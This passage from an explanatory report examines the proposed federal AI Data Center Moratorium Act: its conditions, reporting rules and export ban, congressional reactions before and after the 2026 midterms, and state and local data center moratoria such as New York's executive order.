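Because of the second requirement, construction would still be illegal if Congress passed laws that achieved all eight results but did not terminate the moratorium. No official could lift the halt, and no company could ask a court to declare the conditions met. The bill sets no expiry date or scheduled review, and it does not let the president exempt a project. *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, also recommends a national halt, but a "time-bound" one. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office, calls the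 prohibition "temporary", but it would end only if Congress acted.

The list also would not bind a later Congress, which could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions. But it would set terms for a bargain. The industry would want the halt lifted, and the bill's supporters could refuse to vote for that until they got the other laws. A deadline would weaken their position, because the companies could wait for it. This is probably the best argument for leaving out a deadline, though without one, a Congress that could not agree on anything would leave the halt in place indefinitely.

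Most of the conditions state a result without a method. The first condition resembles the approval process for new medicines, but the bill does not name a reviewing agency, a test for safety or a time limit for decisions. It also does not define an AI product, so the term could cover anything from a powerful new model to a spelling checker. The second condition requires policies that "prevent" job displacement, which is much harder than helping people who lose their jobs. On a strict reading, the rule on utility bills would forbid even a one-cent increase, and the environmental rule would block almost any large building.

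The bill's provision on local consent leaves open whether the "community" is the town, the county or everyone served by the same utility. This matters because a data center can affect electricity customers far beyond the town where it stands. Some places also lack the power to refuse, because Pennsylvania and Virginia do not allow local moratoria. Legis1 notes that Congress cannot order state legislators or officials to act. So it would probably have to put the duty on developers, for instance by barring them from building without a favorable local vote.

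The subsidy rule covers state and local money as well as federal money. Troutman Pepper Locke counts 38 states that offer data centers tax incentives, 28 of which are considering ending or reducing them. The bill does not specify whether tax incentives count as subsidies. If they do, this condition would end one of the main ways states compete for data centers.

Other bills could meet some of the Moratorium Act's conditions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (2026), members of Congress have introduced at least a dozen bills intended mainly to make data centers pay for their own electricity demand or keep those costs away from other customers. In July 2026 a House committee voted to advance one of them, the Ratepayer Protection Act. If it became law, it might satisfy the condition on electricity bills, but under the Moratorium Act construction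 would remain illegal until Congress dealt with the other seven conditions.

Critics object to this breadth. Purser calls the conditions a "progressive policy grab bag" and argues that tying so many problems together makes Congress less likely to solve any of them. Thompson and Richesin (2026), analysts at S&P Global, write that the bill's scope and "vague plan" suggest "theatrics". A reader replying under Purser's article defended the combination as coalition-building that takes people's worries about jobs or the environment seriously while introducing them to the wider risks of AI. That is a good reason to put the subjects in one campaign, but a weaker reason to make each a legal condition for the same building permit, since a town that wants a data center and has settled its worries about water and noise would still have to wait for a national policy on AI and employment.

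Ocasio-Cortez's office softened the description of one condition when it announced the House version. Sanders's announcement said AI products must not threaten "the future of humanity", among other things. Hers replaced that phrase with "long-term economic and social stability". The legal text did not change, so the House bill still refers to the future of humanity.

### Reports and enforcement

Every three months, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a report on AI data centers and publish it online. The report would give each center's energy and water use, greenhouse gas emissions, wastewater, heat, cooling chemicals and noise. It would also cover wages and benefits, the number of temporary and permanent jobs, financial arrangements, and any agreements about land, utilities or dealings with government.

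These rules would address the complaints about secrecy in places such as Saline Township. Thompson and Richesin conclude that the reports would essentially eliminate nondisclosure agreements for operators of AI data centers. That conclusion may be overstated, because the bill requires reports to "include" the agreements but does not specify whether this means full contracts or summaries. The bill also does not require developers to tell residents about a project before they have a data center to report on, and by then the local council may already have voted. A rival proposal, Representative Greg Landsman's No Harm Data Center Act, would address this more directly by forbidding AI companies to offer nondisclosure agreements to municipal officials, according to Thompson Coburn's *Congress Struggles with Data Center Policy* (2026).

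The reporting rules are the most practical part of the bill, because they would take effect immediately and be useful even to people who oppose a halt. Much of the argument about data centers depends on figures that companies keep private. The bill would let the Energy Department obtain those figures by issuing subpoenas, demanding written answers and inspecting sites.

Each report must also include a certification that the data center "has not utilized" any federal, state or local subsidy. This makes little sense as written, because many operating data centers have received tax breaks and could not truthfully certify this. The bill does not prohibit them from having taken subsidies or specify what happens if they cannot provide the certification. Requiring data centers to list their subsidies would have given the public more information.

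The bill sets no fines or criminal penalties for building during the moratorium and puts no agency in charge of stopping the work. The Energy Department could investigate and make "future permitting" depend on compliance. But local and state governments issue most of the permits a data center needs, and the bill does not explain how a federal department would withhold them. The Justice Department could presumably ask a court to order a builder to stop. Large companies and their lenders probably wouldn't defy such an order openly, so the lack of fines might matter less for a visible campus than for a quiet upgrade inside an existing building.

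### The export ban

The bill's last section would require the Secretary of Commerce, from the day of enactment, to prohibit exports of "computing infrastructure hardware" to any country without laws comparable to those on the bill's list. The ban would apply to hardware for use in AI data centers, or otherwise for training or running AI models at scale. It would also cover reexports, meaning shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers between users within a foreign country.

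The bill's definition covers semiconductors and anything that contains integrated circuits, including ordinary computers, network equipment and data storage. This is broader than the sponsors' summary, which refers to "advanced AI chips and computing hardware". Whether a company could sell a product abroad would depend on the intended use. It could sell a hard drive to a foreign accounting firm, but not the same hard drive to a foreign AI data center.

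The scope of the export ban depends on what "AI data center" means, but the export section doesn't define the term. The definition with the 20-megawatt test applies only "in this section", meaning the section on the construction halt. The Commerce Department would probably borrow that definition, and the ban could then also stop the sale of equipment for a foreign supercomputer that runs no AI.

To receive exports, a country would need laws comparable to everything on the list, including those on shared wealth, subsidies and union jobs. No country appears to have them all. The United States does not, which is why the bill would impose a moratorium at home. The export ban would therefore at first cover close allies as well as rivals, with no exemptions or licenses for trusted buyers. The ban also has no end date, and a law ending the construction moratorium would not automatically lift it.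 American companies could be building data centers again while the Commerce Department still refused exports to countries without comparable laws.

Sanders's office explained the ban as a way to stop a global race to eliminate jobs or to build "an AI that destroys the planet". The ban responds to statements in the findings by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic that they would support slowing down if others did too. A domestic halt alone would not meet that condition, so the bill tries to meet it by withholding hardware until other governments change their laws. It does not call for negotiations or a treaty.

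Purser accepts that American control over the most advanced chips could support international cooperation on AI safety, but she objects that the bill would use that influence to advance domestic priorities, "many of which have nothing to do with AI safety". This is a strong criticism of the drafting, because a government might agree to test dangerous models before release but refuse to adopt American rules on apprenticeships, and under this bill it would get no more hardware than a government that had agreed to nothing. A narrower clause that required only comparable safety laws would give other countries a clearer reason to cooperate, though it might still not stop companies from moving their data centers abroad.

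## Who in Washington has backed or opposed the moratorium?

When Sanders called for a national moratorium in December 2025, only a few progressive House members backed him. By late 2026, the House version of his bill had at least 14 cosponsors. The top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee and one Republican senator had also each called for a national halt. Democratic leaders in Congress have not endorsed one, and the Trump administration opposes it. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, which improves the moratorium's chances in committee, but Trump could still veto any bill.

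### The first reactions

Representative Rashida Tlaib of Michigan endorsed the call outright, and Representative Ilhan Omar of Minnesota said a moratorium "would be a good idea", according to the January Business Insider report that News Controller reposted. Democratic Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii wrote in December that he didn't want a moratorium, though he thought Sanders was right that the country was "sleepwalking past risks which alarm even the optimists". Ocasio-Cortez, who would introduce the House bill five months later, said she had not yet decided on the policy, but she said data centers were "uncontrollably jacking up people's energy costs".

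Representative Mark Pocan of Wisconsin thought Sanders was "pointing out the right problems" but said, "this Congress isn't going to do that." Pocan's doubt was about a Republican Congress, so the midterms have weakened it. Schatz objected to the policy itself, so a change of majority doesn't address his objection.

Republicans mostly dismissed the idea. Even Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, one of the party's harshest critics of the AI industry, said that if companies wanted to build and "local folks want to give them permits", the decision belonged to local voters. That position would allow local bans like the one in St. Charles, Missouri, but would also let other towns approve data centers.

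David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, attacked the proposal in December. He wrote that Sanders "would block new data centers even if states want them" and even if they generated their own power, and concluded that the debate was not really about states' rights or affordability. He was right about the effect of a national moratorium, since the bill Sanders introduced in March makes no exception for willing states or for data centers with their own power plants. But Sacks also accused Sanders of "stopping progress completely so China wins the AI race". That goes too far because a halt to construction would not stop AI development.

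### The March launch

By March 25 Ocasio-Cortez had decided to back the moratorium, and she and Sanders announced the bill together. She cited higher utility bills near data centers and warned that companies were using AI to automate the collection of personal data from subway rides, TikTok posts and Alexa speakers. Sanders also criticized his allies, saying the Democratic leadership was not taking AI "anywhere near as seriously as it should". NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production* reports that he blamed Congress's inaction on the industry's political spending, which he put at $150 million or more.

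The Democratic senators who spoke against the bill gave another reason, competition with China. Mark Warner of Virginia said the same day that a moratorium "would be idiocy". John Fetterman of Pennsylvania agreed with Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who had compared a moratorium to waving a "surrender flag". Daly (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, that most lawmakers of both parties had rejected the idea and that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber.

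A week before the launch, the White House published a legislative blueprint that asked Congress to "preempt state AI laws" the administration considered too burdensome. The blueprint also covered protecting children and preventing surging electricity costs, so the administration accepted that two of Sanders's complaints deserved a federal response, but it wanted one that would not slow the industry. Sanders wanted federal law to stop construction even in states that welcomed it, while the administration wanted to stop states from restricting AI even if their voters demanded it. Hawley had wanted in January to leave the matter to the states, which neither plan would do.

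### House Democrats disagree

On June 24, Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version of Sanders's bill with nine cosponsors, all Democrats. In a statement from her office, she blamed the lack of federal AI law for Immigration and Customs Enforcement's use of AI to surveil Americans, sexually explicit deepfakes of women and children, and higher electric bills, the only one of these harms that comes from data centers themselves.

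Five more Democrats had cosponsored the House version of Sanders's bill by late August, bringing the total to 14. They were LaMonica McIver of New Jersey, Maxine Waters and Mark DeSaulnier of California, Shomari Figures of Alabama and Kweisi Mfume of Maryland. Omar was not a cosponsor, despite her praise in January.

Figures was the second cosponsor from Alabama, after Terri Sewell. The announcement from Sewell's office, *Rep. Sewell Cosponsors Legislation to Pause AI Data Center Construction* (2026), cites concern among communities in her district about data centers' "enormous demands for water and other public resources." It describes the bill as a pause on "large" AI data centers, although the bill's definition is wider.

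Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the top Democrat on Energy and Commerce, endorsed a national moratorium on the same day that Ocasio-Cortez introduced her bill. At the start of a subcommittee session on much milder legislation, he said Congress should take "this political groundswell seriously with a data center moratorium". Siegel (2026) noted in *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium* that no Democrat with as much power over energy and environmental law had supported the policy before. The House bill went to Pallone's committee and, because of its export ban, to Foreign Affairs, but Pallone was not among its cosponsors in late August.

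Sanders's colleagues were slow to back the moratorium. A week later, Siegel and Portuondo (2026), in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, called the approach "radioactive" even as worry about data centers grew in both parties. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said a moratorium was "certainly not a position that I've articulated at this moment". Chuck Schumer, the party's leader in the Senate, told union leaders on July 14 that Democrats wanted data centers to pay their fair share, "but we have not said, 'Don't build data centers.'"

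By the end of July Pallone had adjusted his position. He told Siegel (2026), in *Pallone plots data center crackdown*, that as committee chair he would first seek "federal guardrails": pollution rules, standards for where companies can build, and protections for electricity customers. If Congress couldn't agree on those, he said, a moratorium was a real possibility. He came to the idea because about half a dozen towns in his district had recently imposed moratoria or rejected major projects. Kathy Castor of Florida, a senior Democrat on the committee, said she understood the local pressure but didn't think Congress could "just stop everything now".

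Sanders would halt construction first and make the industry negotiate to resume it, while Pallone would negotiate first and keep a moratorium as a threat. Pallone's plan is easier for nervous colleagues to support because they could vote for pollution rules without voting to stop construction. But the threat is weak, because if Congress lacks the votes for pollution rules, it almost certainly lacks the votes for a moratorium, and the companies know this. The threat would become more credible if states kept imposing their own pauses, as New York had done that month, because developers might then prefer a single set of federal rules.

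### The bills that compete with a moratorium

Most of the rival bills deal with who pays for data centers' electricity. The Ratepayer Protection Act, which got furthest, would require state utility regulators to consider a federal standard under which large customers pay for the grid upgrades they need, but regulators could reject it. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill unanimously in July, and the full House passed it 417–3 in September.

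The House-passed data center bill then failed twice in the Senate. On September 17, Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, did. Republicans tried again on September 30 with a procedural vote that needed 60 senators, including at least seven Democrats. Democrats blocked the bill because they thought it did not go far enough, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* (2026) reported. "The bill is a fraud, plain and simple," said Schumer, who wanted the payments to be mandatory. Heinrich's alternative would direct the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate power markets, to make large customers pay for the upgrades.

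Schumer had a fair point about the bill's text, but nearly every House Democrat had voted for the bill, Castor had cosponsored it, and Democrats had earlier called it a good first step. The election probably contributed to the change. Husted was running for reelection against the Democrat Sherrod Brown, and campaign ads had labeled him the "face of data centers", according to ABC News' *Republicans tee up bill on data centers* (2026). Punchbowl News, quoted in Goddard's *Senate Democrats Block Data Center Bill* (2026), said Democrats had to choose between looking bad and giving Husted a win on the defining issue of his race. Democrats denied that politics played any role.

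The main proposals would restrict developers to very different degrees.

| Proposal | Main backers | What it would do | Could companies still build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium Act | Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez | Halt construction and upgrades until Congress passes AI laws and ends the halt | No |
| GRID Act | Hawley, Richard Blumenthal (Democrat, Connecticut) | Keep new data centers of 20 megawatts or more off the grid | Yes, with their own power |
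| GRID Savings Act | Senate Democrats | Make data centers of 150 megawatts or more cover the grid costs they cause | Yes |
| No Tax Breaks for Data Centers Act | Hawley | End special tax breaks for major technology companies that build in low-income communities | Yes |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Husted, Castor | Make state regulators consider charging large customers for grid upgrades | Yes |

The GRID Act comes closest to a moratorium in its practical effect, because a company that could not get its own turbines or other power source would have to wait. It uses the 20-megawatt threshold that is part of the Moratorium Act's definition, but has no separate test for AI. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill in February, a month before Sanders introduced his.

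Congress could pass all four alternatives without addressing most of Sanders's argument, because none would do anything about job losses, children's use of chatbots or the loss of human control over AI, the concerns he put first. That may be an advantage for a member of Congress whose voters complain mainly about their electric bills.

Some Republicans want to build on a pledge that large technology companies signed with Trump in March to pay for the power their data centers need. Everett (2026) reported in *Britt* in September that Senator Katie Britt of Alabama wants Congress to make the pledge law. This would answer Sanders's complaint at his launch that voters needed more than voluntary assurances, but only for electricity.

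Possible Democratic candidates for president in 2028 are also divided over whether to halt new AI data centers or set rules for them. *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* (Cohen, 2026) contrasts Ocasio-Cortez's bill with a resolution for a data center "bill of rights" from Representative Ro Khanna of California. Most House resolutions don't bind anyone outside Congress, so Khanna's principles would probably need a further bill to take effect. Both politicians are trying to use an issue on which Trump disagrees with many voters. He said that only communities intent on being "backwards and poor" would resist AI data centers. When asked about the remark, Ocasio-Cortez suggested putting one in Mar-a-Lago, his Florida estate.

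### After the midterms

Democrats won a landslide majority in the House and took control of the Senate after a campaign in which data centers were a major issue. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) describes a Newsweek analysis which found that the lawmakers who had most strongly supported faster data center construction were the most likely to lose their seats. However, faster construction was Trump's policy, and many of its supporters would have lost anyway in an election this good for Democrats. Mike Rogers, a Republican who backed a moratorium, also lost his Senate race in Michigan.

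Sanders treated the result as a mandate. There were "no more excuses", he wrote on X, and "Democrats must deliver."

Josh Hawley became the first Republican senator to call for a moratorium, Merino (2026) reported on November 11 in *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium*. In January he had left the matter to local voters. His post on X listed a "MORATORIUM on data centers" among five things Senate Republicans should do in their last six weeks in the majority, along with defunding Planned Parenthood and suspending the gas tax. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) describes the demand as a reaction to heavy Republican losses, some of them in deeply conservative states.

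Hawley and Sanders now both call for a moratorium, but on different terms. Hawley's spokesperson told Merino that he wants a halt until Congress passes "a bill of rights giving taxpayers guarantees of no rate increases". A strong law on electricity costs would give Hawley what he asked for but meet only one of the eight conditions in Sanders's bill. They could both vote to start a moratorium and later disagree about when to end it.

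Other senators have supported state or local moratoria. Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, said in July that he would "certainly support" local moratoria because "people in Kansas are on fire". Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, called in August for a statewide moratorium after visiting the site of a proposed OpenAI data center. He would lift it for projects that don't raise water or electricity bills, don't pollute, and involve no nondisclosure agreements or sweetheart deals. These conditions resemble some of Sanders's, but a single developer could meet them without action by Congress.

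Blumenthal has not called for a moratorium, although he worked with Hawley on the GRID Act. Matt Hasan, an economist and AI strategist whom Newsweek interviewed, warned against confusing a coalition that demands accountability with "one prepared to halt construction nationally". The past year's record supports his warning. Members of one chamber of Congress have been nearly unanimous on electricity costs and members of the other have formed a bipartisan partnership on the issue, but only one Republican senator and a minority of Democrats support stopping construction nationwide.

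On November 17 Food & Water Watch, which had organized the original letter to Congress, held a press conference outside the Capitol to urge Congress to pass the moratorium bill. Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee and an original cosponsor, said the White House was "asleep at the switch when it comes to AI". Chellie Pingree of Maine, who was not among the cosponsors in August, talked about electricity prices, pollution and health. Two newly elected Democrats, Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan, also called for a moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

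### Unions, companies and campaign groups

Unions have reasons both to support and to oppose the moratorium. A construction union that backed the bill would be giving up jobs its members have now for better terms on jobs that might come back in a year or in ten. Office and warehouse workers stand to lose little from a halt and might gain some protection from automation. Schumer assured union leaders that his party had not said "Don't build data centers," which suggests he was thinking about the construction jobs.

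The technology companies have responded mainly by promising to pay for electricity rather than by debating Sanders's proposed halt. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon all signed Trump's March pledge. Trump acknowledged that the pledge was partly for public relations, saying that the companies "need some PR help" because people think a new data center will raise their bills. Pallone's staff spent four months meeting companies, including Google, Anthropic and Meta, to ask about energy use, environmental effects and dealings with local residents. He planned to use the answers to draft his guardrails.

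The midterms seem to have made the industry's advisers more anxious, and two industry figures talked about how to keep building. John Ashford, who runs the public relations firm Hawthorn Group, told Edwards that data center companies faced "a fundamentally new political reality" and would have to work with communities and win over new lawmakers. Jason Williamson, chief executive of the AI startup MythWorx, saw an opening for "common sense legislation" that Republicans could claim as a win.

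On the other side, several progressive groups have campaigned for the Moratorium Act itself. Progressive Secretary's *Tell Congress to pass the "Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act"*, a form letter for voters to send to their representatives, lists Demand Progress, People Power United and the Democracy for America Advocacy Fund among them. These are general political organizations, while the coalition that first wrote to Congress was mostly environmental groups. Support has therefore spread beyond people who work on energy and water, which fits the range of reasons Sanders gives for the moratorium.

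### What passage would take

The Senate sent Sanders's bill to its Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee on March 25, and the official history showed no further action by late August. His bill and Ocasio-Cortez's House version will both lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so they would have to reintroduce them. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects someone to offer a similar proposal in the new Congress but told Edwards it was "unclear how much steam it will gain".

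The House would be the easier chamber. Pallone is in line to chair Energy and Commerce and could schedule hearings and a vote. McGovern is in a similar position on the Rules Committee, which sets the terms for debating most major bills on the floor. But the majority's leaders decide which bills reach the floor, and Jeffries has avoided backing the moratorium. If every member voted, supporters would need 218 votes. In August, the bill had only 15 sponsors and cosponsors, including Ocasio-Cortez, though many members vote for bills they never cosponsored.

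In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to get to a final vote. Three Democrats, Schatz, Warner and Fetterman, have publicly rejected a moratorium, and Sanders would need another Republican vote to replace each Democrat who opposes it. Hawley is the only Republican to offer support so far, and he wants different terms. The Senate can pass some budget measures, mainly on taxes and spending, by a simple majority. A ban on construction would probably not qualify, though a tax on data centers might.

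President Trump has promoted data center construction since his first year back in office, and his administration argues that a moratorium would help China. Congress could override his veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted. The Ratepayer Protection Act received 417 votes in the House, but it imposed almost no requirements, and Trump had said he would sign it. To survive a veto, a bill strong enough to satisfy Sanders would need votes from dozens of House Republicans and a large bloc of Senate Republicans, against a president of their own party.

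Supporters could seek narrower limits in the meantime. Pingree, who is in line to lead the House subcommittee that writes the Interior Department's budget, could try to bar the department from spending money to open federal land to data centers, a step Trump's July 2025 order encouraged. The restriction would not apply to private land, and Trump would still have to sign the spending bill. But he would find it harder to veto than a standalone moratorium because a veto could also cut off money for national parks.

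Experts who spoke to Edwards after the election mostly expected rules that let construction continue. Lauren Bridges of the University of Virginia thought Democrats would focus on electricity rates, environmental reporting and secrecy in local approvals. Tim Profeta of Duke University "would not be surprised" if new Democratic leaders paused development while they weighed its costs and benefits, but he also expected them to look for ways to build responsibly. Tarnowski thought more federal mandates were likely. Even those would need Trump's signature, and so far he has offered to sign only a bill that lets state regulators say no.

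## What have states, cities and voters done?

Denver's mayor announced a moratorium on new data centers on February 23, 2026. In a statement from his office, Sanders took this as a sign that his own proposal no longer looked "radical, fringe and Luddite". The Denver City Council adopted a one-year moratorium on May 18, according to CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?* Hundreds of other local governments have also paused or banned data centers, and New York has stopped issuing some state permits for the largest ones. On November 3, voters chose the more restrictive option in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Officials have mostly justified these steps by citing electricity, water and land, while Sanders was mainly concerned about the effects of AI itself.

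### How many places have acted

When Sen. Bernie Sanders announced his bill on March 25, his office counted more than 100 communities with moratoria and 12 states with proposals for statewide ones. The number of local moratoria has since grown several times over, but nobody keeps an official register, and unofficial counts differ widely.

The highest count comes from GatherGov, a company that monitors the meetings, agendas and minutes of thousands of local governments. Adhikari (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker*, used those records to identify 632 jurisdictions that had recently paused data centers as of September 10. This method should catch small towns whose votes never make the news. ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) gives a later, lower count of nearly 500 towns, cities and counties with a moratorium or ban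 as of October 7.

Other trackers count different things. The National League of Cities listed 76 local governments in August, including some whose attempts at a moratorium had failed. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) notes that the League's list is not exhaustive. Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cites a count by the news site Heatmap of more than 530 local laws that ban or restrict data centers. A restriction may be a zoning limit that still lets companies build, and one town can pass several laws. Engineering Inc.'s *Pausing Progress?* reports 127 restrictions from a tracker that counts only active ones, so an expired pause would no longer be included.

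The growth in local restrictions is clearer than their total number. The last tracker's count had risen from 116 in two weeks. Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, reported in June that most local bans and moratoria since 2023 had been adopted in 2026, mainly in the Midwest and South. Michigan had 34 communities with moratoria by April and Georgia at least 24, according to Bommarito. Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, found that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. In California, local governments passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoria or bans between June and late October, according to Ortiz (2026), in *California cities pull the plug on data centers*.

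Officials have also begun to act earlier. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, describes governments from Alaska to Florida that adopted rules or pauses before any developer had proposed a project. Acting early helps them avoid the situation in Saline Township, where the board had to decide on a data center under pressure from a lawsuit. A developer who files first can argue that the older rules apply. In Lordstown, Ohio, the developer of a proposed $3.6 billion data center is suing the village, arguing that it enacted a ban and then a moratorium after the company had filed its plan, CommercialSearch reports.

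### How much construction the halts have stopped

Local moratoria have so far delayed little of the national buildout. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, examined planned data centers project by project in October. About 21 gigawatts of planned capacity was in areas with moratoria, but the firm expected delays to only three projects, totaling about 2.3 gigawatts. It expected 38 gigawatts to come online nationwide in 2027. Most moratoria miss "the site, the permit, or the timeline", according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. For example, a county's moratorium might not cover land inside a city, a developer might already hold the permits it needs, or a six-month pause might end before the developer is ready to build.

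Local opposition as a whole has done more than moratoriums alone. Tom's Hardware reports that opponents blocked more than 75 data center projects worth USD130 billion in the first four months of 2026. This is compatible with SemiAnalysis's finding, because a council can reject a rezoning request, or a developer can give up after a hostile meeting, without any moratorium. SemiAnalysis also looked at projects that developers had already planned, so its figure would leave out any that they never proposed because of a pause. A source quoted by CommercialSearch said a moratorium "might as well be a ban" in an industry where companies compete to open first.

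### How much credit Sanders can take

Some local governments paused new data centers before Sanders called for a moratorium. Douglas and Coweta counties in Georgia had done so by May 2025, and DeKalb County followed with a 100-day pause in July. The DeKalb resolution cited diesel generator emissions, water demand, stormwater, noise and possible increases in electric rates, according to Bommarito.

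The steepest rise came in early 2026, after Sanders's December video, but Bommarito attributes it to developers proposing large campuses in communities that had no zoning rules for them. Those proposals would have reached the same towns if Sanders had said nothing. The officials' reasons also support this explanation. Charlotte, North Carolina, acted because of worries over electricity and water prices, and most places wanted time to write development standards.

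Sanders did not claim to have inspired Denver. His February statement described its mayor as following "city councils and state officials across the country". The best sign of a wider influence is in New York, where The Highland County Press' *New York governor urged pull plug AI data centers* mentioned his call for a national moratorium when it covered the campaign for a state halt. That shows that people connected the two, but not that his call changed any legislator's vote. He may have made a halt seem more respectable to politicians already under pressure from residents, but it is at least as likely that the local fights made his proposal seem less radical.

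### New York's statewide halt

*New York Democrats propose sweeping pause on data center construction* (French, 2026) reports that Democratic legislators in New York proposed a bill in February 2026 that would have frozen state and local approvals for data centers for three years. In June, State Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblywoman Didi Barrett introduced a much milder bill with a shorter pause. Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, had suggested that local governments were better placed to make decisions about data centers, according to the Washington Examiner's *New York on track to pass yearlong data center ban*. Gonzalez argued that "it is reasonable to have a pause", quoted in WXXI News' *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026).

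New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on June 4. It would stop new state permits for one year for data centers with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more. The New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026) adds that the bill would require environmental assessments, labor protections and new rate classes for electricity and water. A rate class is a group of customers with its own prices, so utilities could charge data centers for the costs they cause.

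Instead of signing the bill, Hochul issued Executive Order No. 62 on July 14. It took effect immediately and made New York the first state with a halt of this kind. Her staff said an order was the fastest route and that she would keep negotiating with the legislature, according to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026). The order cites requests to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data center demand to the state's grid, including more than 8 gigawatts requested in 2025.

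The order requires the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to set aside environmental permit applications to build or expand any data center that can use 50 megawatts or more, unless the department had found the application complete before July 14. It exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) notes that local governments can still issue their own permits, and that the halt covers only discretionary state permits, where officials have to use judgment. A project that needs only routine state registrations can go ahead. The law firm also suggests that clients consider redesigning projects to stay below 50 megawatts.

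The halt lasts until another agency, the Department of Public Service, finishes a statewide environmental study of data centers. Hochul has said this should take about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline. The study must cover energy, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. It does not have to consider whether AI will eliminate jobs or escape human control. The state could therefore meet the order's requirements and resume issuing permits without addressing most of what Sanders said in his December video.

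In the meantime, state agencies are to draw up ways for data centers to pay for grid improvements and a framework for towns to use in negotiating with developers over matters such as local hiring, union labor and contributions to community funds. These are closer to the conditions in Sanders's bill, although the order asks the agencies only to consider the payments.

Business groups said the pause could hurt the state, while Hochul said it was needed to allow time for new rules (Hughes and Chayes, 2026, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*). Supporters of the bill thought she had done too little. Assemblymember Anna Kelles welcomed the order but objected that data centers below 50 megawatts can also have serious effects. In *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*, she wrote that the bill would require a separate rate class, while the order only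 has regulators consider how to protect customers. The bill's study would also be broader, covering farmland, electronic waste and public health.

The order is stricter than the bill in one respect. The bill would exempt projects whose construction had begun by the date it took effect. The order has no such exception, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), so its effect on a project depends on whether the permit application was complete.

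No lawsuit against the order seems to have attracted public attention by early December. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that the bill had not yet reached Hochul on December 2, when Gonzalez spoke at a rally. If Hochul signed it, the bill would lower the threshold to 20 megawatts and put many of the protections into law, making them harder for a later governor to undo than an executive order.

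### Maine, Texas and Charlotte

Maine nearly acted before New York. Its legislature passed a halt on large new data centers in April 2026 that would have run until October 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Tom's Hardware reports that she did so because of the bill's effect in one place. Statewide halts are open to this kind of objection because, unlike local pauses, they overrule towns that want a data center.

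Legislators in at least 15 states had introduced moratorium bills by August, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). Only New York's and Maine's had passed by July. In August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, announced a pause on approving new data centers until the state had audited their connections to its electric grid. Texas is one of the largest data center markets, so its pause could affect far more construction than most local ones. SemiAnalysis did not include the Texas pause in its estimate.

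Charlotte's moratorium is typical of the local measures. In June, the city council voted unanimously to pause new data centers for 150 days, leaving existing projects alone. A few places, including Cheyenne, Wyoming, and Gardner, Kansas, have rejected moratoriums, but Route Fifty reports that most attempts to pass them have succeeded.

| Measure | Data centers covered | When the halt ends | Projects already under way | Status |
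|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York executive order | 50 megawatts or more | When the state finishes its environmental study | Exempt if the state permit application was complete | In force since July 14 |
| New York bill | 20 megawatts or more | After one year | Exempt if construction had begun | Passed June 4, unsigned on December 2 |
| Maine bill | Large new ones | October 2027 | Aimed at new projects | Vetoed in April |
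| Charlotte moratorium | All new ones | After 150 days | Exempt | Adopted in June |
| Sanders's Moratorium Act | AI use "at scale", or over 20 megawatts with dense racks or liquid cooling | When Congress has passed AI laws and ends the halt | Work must stop | In committee |

### How these pauses differ from Sanders's bill

Most local moratoria last 6 to 12 months, according to Bommarito, and are meant to give local governments time to write permanent rules. A council stops accepting or approving applications while its planners draft rules on issues such as noise, water and distance from homes, and then votes on them. The local government that imposes the halt can therefore end it by finishing the rules. Under Sanders's bill, by contrast, construction would wait for Congress to settle questions about employment, AI safety and the distribution of wealth.

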